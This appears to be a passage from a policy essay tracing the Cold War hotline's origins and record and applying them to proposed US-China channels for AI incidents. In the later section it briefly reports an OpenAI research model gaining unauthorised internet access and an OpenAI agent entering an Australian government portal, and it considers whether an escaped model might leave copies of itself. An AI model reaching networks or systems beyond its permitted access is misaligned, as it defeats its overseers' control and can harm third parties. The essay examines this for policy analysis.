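The most promising link between the conversation and the American decision is William Foster, who heard Szilard's account on 11 October 1960 and later directed the agency in which Willrich drafted the negotiating instructions. However, the letters Foster wrote on the notepaper of his employer, the Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation (1960), don't support this link, because they are about meetings of scientists.

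So is the memorandum that Szilard sent him on 13 April 1962, five days before the American delegation proposed rapid communications in Geneva. If the two men had been working together for a direct line, this would have been a natural time to mention it. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Foster had also seen the memorandum that Szilard wrote before his talk with Khrushchev, and Szilard may have discussed the line there.

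Szilard could also have influenced the Soviet decision without any American knowing. Soviet officials preparing the reply of April 1963 might have consulted a Soviet transcript of his conversation with Khrushchev, if one exists. A Soviet document from those months that cited the transcript would be strong evidence of his influence.

Schelling's claim needs the same kind of support. He led a government committee on accidental war in 1961, and the working paper of December 1962 resembles his arguments, but other officials could have reached the same conclusions. He was still much closer to the decision than Szilard. The American proposal developed separately within the government, and the missile crisis is enough to explain why both sides hurried. They would probably have built the line even if Szilard had never met Khrushchev. At most, the evidence suggests that Szilard made the idea more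 familiar to Khrushchev.

### What leaders did with the line

The best-documented use came in June 1967, when Israel, supported by the United States, fought several Arab states supported by the Soviet Union. Neither leadership used the line in the tense weeks before the war, but they exchanged twenty messages once it had begun. President Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted a ceasefire. The Americans also used the line to keep the Soviets from misunderstanding the US fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The Soviets could check such messages against what their own forces saw.

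A message that failed the same test could do harm. On the morning of 10 June, Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about an end to Israeli operations in Syria was "not borne out". To Moscow, Johnson looked either badly informed or dishonest. Kosygin threatened military action if the fighting did not stop within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to appear tough and ordered the US Sixth Fleet to move close to the Syrian coast.

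The crisis then eased, partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline had intensified the crisis at this point. Kosygin could have sent the threat through an embassy, but it would have arrived more slowly and Johnson might have had less reason to answer it with ships. Miller also cites the historians Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that the leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it lagged behind the hotline messages.

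The CIA had expected leaders to use a direct line for more than explaining accidents, and later presidents also used it to put pressure on Moscow. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draft a hotline message that, he later wrote, was meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. In it Nixon told the Soviet leaders that time was of the essence if both sides were to avoid consequences that neither wanted. President Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

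However, the public record may give too harsh a picture of the hotline. The Department of Defense noted in 1977 that former presidents had released information only about the exchanges of 1967, and a message that quietly prevented trouble is less likely to appear in a memoir than a threat. None of the known messages concerned a stray bomber or an accidental launch, the kind of emergency that Schelling and the CIA had considered most suitable for a direct line, so they cannot show how well the line would work in one.

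### Agreed warnings and new equipment

The 1963 memorandum did not list the events that the governments had to report. They dealt with this on 30 September 1971 in an agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, often called the accidents agreement. It introduced incident notification, a duty to tell the other side quickly about a specified kind of dangerous event.

A 1976 protocol, which the Department of Defense attached to its paper, made the warnings faster to send. The two governments agreed in advance on a full text for each of six situations, so an operator had to transmit only the word "ATOM" and a number.

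| Code | Situation | Purpose of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | An accident or an unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation | To notify |
| 222 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects | To ask for clarification |
| 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | To ask for clarification |
| 444 | A failed launch sends an unarmed missile toward or beyond the border in a way the other side could misread | To notify |
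| 555 | One side detects an unexplained nuclear incident and may misread the other's actions | To ask for clarification |
| 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident occurs and the other side may misread the sender's actions | To notify |

A government that received a request for clarification had to urgently send any relevant information it had, whereas the 1963 memorandum had let it leave questions unanswered. A government that knew of a failed launch and said nothing was now breaking an agreement, so its silence gave its adversary more reason to suspect an attack. But the codes could not prove that a message was true, and a government planning an attack could still send a false one.

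Negotiators from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks prepared a second agreement, signed on the same day, to add satellite circuits to the hotline. The *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984) provided for fax machines, which were working by 1986 and could send a page at a time. The teleprinters went out of service two years later. On 1 January 2008 the governments switched to a dedicated computer network, with email for the leaders' messages and chat for the operators. In 2013 a White House spokeswoman told AP that the connection also included a telephone and would soon have video.

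Even after these changes, it was unclear whether the line would survive a nuclear war. Schelling had wanted communications that would let two governments stop a war they had started by mistake. Miller quotes a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the hotline might not survive anything beyond a very limited nuclear exchange. In 1991 the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion and argued that a better line would cost almost nothing compared with its possible value.

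Schelling had thought of the hotline as the first of many preparations for calming a crisis. In 1984 he complained that it had not led to many more ways to exchange reassuring information or arrange urgent negotiations. His judgement was a little severe, since the American and Soviet navies already had an agreement on handling incidents at sea. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and exchange routine notifications under arms control treaties, so an unusual message does not have to go straight to a president.

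In 2020 Miller said the hotline had operated continuously since 1963. Its condition in 2025–26 is harder to establish because the governments disclose little about it. Ordinary telephone and video calls between the presidents do not go through the hotline. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Russia set up a separate line to prevent military clashes. An American official said they had used it once by that November.

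## The episode as a precedent for AI diplomacy and crisis channels

Advocates of a crisis channel for AI often cite the Cold War hotline, but no prominent advocate appears to cite Szilard's meeting with Khrushchev. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) makes the fullest historical argument. Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, takes as models the 1963 agreement that created the hotline and the 1971 agreement that required the superpowers to report nuclear accidents. His history starts with the missile crisis and leaves out everyone who had proposed a direct line before it.

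Other comparisons are looser or use different precedents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people likened the new U.S.-China channel to a Cold War "red telephone", though the original hotline used teleprinters. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, their scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

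Szilard's talk with Khrushchev probably did little to bring about the hotline, so advocates of AI crisis channels can leave him out without weakening their case much. His example is more relevant to the scientists who now discuss AI with colleagues in a rival country.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. President Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

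On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a "notification mechanism" under which each government would warn the other of an AI incident serious enough to threaten national security. The Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports that Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the mechanism.

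By the end of that week, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government published nearly the same sentences but kept the term AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange was due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

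The two governments have therefore committed in writing to a channel, but their statements do not define an incident, set a deadline for replies or name an office at either end. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was one side's spoken account, unlike the written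 statements of September. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the incident channel is operating yet, or whether officials held the promised round of the dialogue separately from the leaders' meeting.

### Unofficial talks among scientists

The closest present-day counterpart to the Pugwash conferences is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in 2024, they issued a joint statement, quoted by Ruhl, warning that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They also proposed red lines for AI development,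 including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

The dialogues' effect on governments is hard to trace. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that concern about extreme risks is no longer one-sided. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said its results were similar to Anthropic's. The dialogues may have contributed to this, but researchers who test similar systems may also reach similar conclusions without meeting. As with Szilard and the Soviet decision of 1963, the best evidence of influence would be an official document that cites the talks.

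A military scare in the autumn of 2020 provides better evidence of what unofficial contacts can do. Chinese commanders feared that Trump would attack China shortly before the American election. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that participants in unofficial talks passed this fear on to the American defence establishment. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the military hotline to reassure his Chinese counterpart. The private participants noticed a misunderstanding that the governments had missed, and Milley had the authority to correct it.

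Szilard never had such a partner in office. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, describes a similar limit on unofficial talks in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He calls them valuable but sees no substitute for direct talks between governments.

Unlike Szilard, AI scientists can offer governments technical knowledge they don't already have. Szilard knew a great deal about nuclear weapons, but so did the American and Soviet governments, which built them. Private companies build the most capable American AI systems, and officials depend on outsiders to understand them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends that both governments bring in safety experts to fill gaps in their knowledge.

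Such people are also losing places to meet. Freeman and McFarland regret the closure of the US Institute of Peace and the decline of the Wilson Center, two institutions funded by Congress that supported exchanges with China. Both writers used to work at the Institute of Peace, so they are not neutral, but the 2020 episode supports their view.

### A test case from September 2026

A recent accident illustrates what an AI channel would have to carry. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how one of the company's research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause began on the Sunday that Bessent and He discussed a notification mechanism in New York. It is unclear whether either of them knew about the incident.

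OpenAI was best placed to know first. In the nuclear case, each government controlled its own weapons, so the officials who learned of an accident worked for the government that had to report it. Here, a company would have to tell an American agency, the agency would have to decide the matter was serious, and an official would then have to contact Beijing. Each step takes time, and the company has commercial and legal reasons to wait until it understands what happened.

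Limited access with no known damage might not have qualified as a threat to national security. But American officials could judge this only after learning what the model had done while it was connected. They would have had to choose between calling early with few facts and calling later with more facts but appearing to have concealed the incident.

The table below shows what Washington might have told Beijing. The messages are hypothetical, and OpenAI's model may never have contacted a Chinese computer.

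| Possible message | What it could expose | What Beijing could check |
|---|---|---|
| The times when the model was online | Little | Whether unusual traffic reached China at those times |
| The Chinese addresses it contacted | Part of OpenAI's monitoring methods | The records of those computers |
| An assurance that it left no copy of itself elsewhere | Little | Almost nothing |
| How it got online | A weakness that spies could exploit | Little, without access to OpenAI's systems |
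| What it is capable of | Commercial and possibly military secrets | Little, if the model is unreleased |

Beijing would probably most want to know whether the model was still running somewhere, but it could not check the answer. The list of addresses would be the most useful message because Beijing could check it, as Moscow could have checked a report of a stray bomber.

A country whose hackers are caught inside a foreign network has every reason to say that an AI model did it by accident, a difficulty that the bomber did not present. An explanation offered after discovery is therefore weak evidence. A warning sent before the other side has noticed anything is stronger evidence, especially if it contains enough detail to shut the intruder out, because a deliberate attacker would ruin his own operation by sending it.

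The call might also have to go the other way. ChinaTechNews reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have detected an American intrusion before anyone in Washington knew that an AI system was responsible. They would then have needed a way to ask about it, like the one the superpowers' 1971 rules provided for unexplained events. The American official who answered would have needed a quick way to find the right company.

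No conversation between governments could have stopped the model. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Ruhl imagines a harder case, in which an AI system in a third country starts accumulating money on the stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing have only minutes to act together, and a channel could help only if officials had already agreed what each side would do. After an accident like OpenAI's, a channel would be most useful in the following hours and days, while the other government was deciding whether it had been attacked.

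### How Beijing has treated earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing already have several hotlines. They announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998, agreed on a military link in 2008 and added a hotline for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland find that China has seldom used such channels in a crisis.

In 1999 American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, neither General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his Chinese counterpart. In February 2023 Beijing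 refused Austin's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Some of these calls went through ordinary diplomatic channels, so not all of them were hotline failures. The refusals were also political decisions, which better equipment would not have changed. Even the rules of the military link allow 48 hours for a response, according to the Dominican Republic Post article, which is slow in a crisis.

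Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines are "seatbelts for speeders" that make American forces feel safe enough to operate close to China. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. And Chinese officials below the top leadership cannot speak to a foreign government until their superiors have decided how to respond, which may take days.

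In 2020, Beijing took the call because it thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted to find out. Milley reportedly promised to call before any American attack. Nobody could verify this promise, yet Freeman and McFarland count the call as a success. The contrast with 2023 suggests that Beijing answers when it fears something the caller can explain, but not when it is angry about something the caller has done.

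After an AI accident, Chinese leaders might welcome contact from Washington or refuse it. If an unidentified system were spreading through Chinese networks, officials there would badly want information. If an American company's model had already done visible damage, the case would look more like the Belgrade bombing, when the American president tried to explain an accident and the Chinese leader did not want to hear from him.

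### Whether to build a channel before a crisis

The main argument for building the channel early is that officials cannot work out definitions, contacts and procedures during an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need a habit of talking first. History only partly supports this. Moscow accepted the hotline only after the missile crisis, and Washington and Beijing began negotiating their presidential line after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. Some analysts conclude that only a severe scare will produce a channel that both sides use. Freeman and McFarland consider it an unacceptable gamble to wait for one. The September agreement shows that governments can at least announce a channel without first having a disaster between them.

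Sceptics reply that there is little evidence that hotlines work. *Call Me Maybe*, an investigation published on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a clear theory of how they might help but great uncertainty about whether they do. Most records are secret, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line. Ruhl concedes both points and still favours an AI channel. His position is defensible because a channel is cheap and the accidents it might contain could do great harm, but the argument is much weaker if the channel makes anyone less careful. The Chinese complaint about seatbelts could apply to AI companies too, if they or their regulators came to rely on a warning system instead of secure containment.

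A channel can also do harm directly. The Washington Times (2020) quoted a warning that hotlines can carry propaganda and deception and might intensify a crisis, as Kosygin's threat over the line did in 1967. Agreed forms for particular incidents would reduce this danger, because a form with fields for times and network addresses leaves less room for threats. Ruhl wants an agreement of this kind for AI, modelled on the 1971 accidents agreement but extended to advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Those clauses would be much harder to accept, because each side would have to reveal its plans when nothing had gone wrong.

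They would also confirm a fear among critics in Washington. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns that they could drift toward enforceable limits on American companies, which would let other countries catch up. An agreement that covered only accidents would avoid most of this objection, because reporting an escaped model does not limit what a company may build.

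The hardest problem is still getting an answer from Beijing. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could then confirm that a warning had arrived while his superiors decided what to say. Washington would at least know that someone in Beijing had the list of addresses and could start checking it. This would work only if the Chinese leadership had authorised the acknowledgement in advance, which the new dialogue could settle before the first incident.
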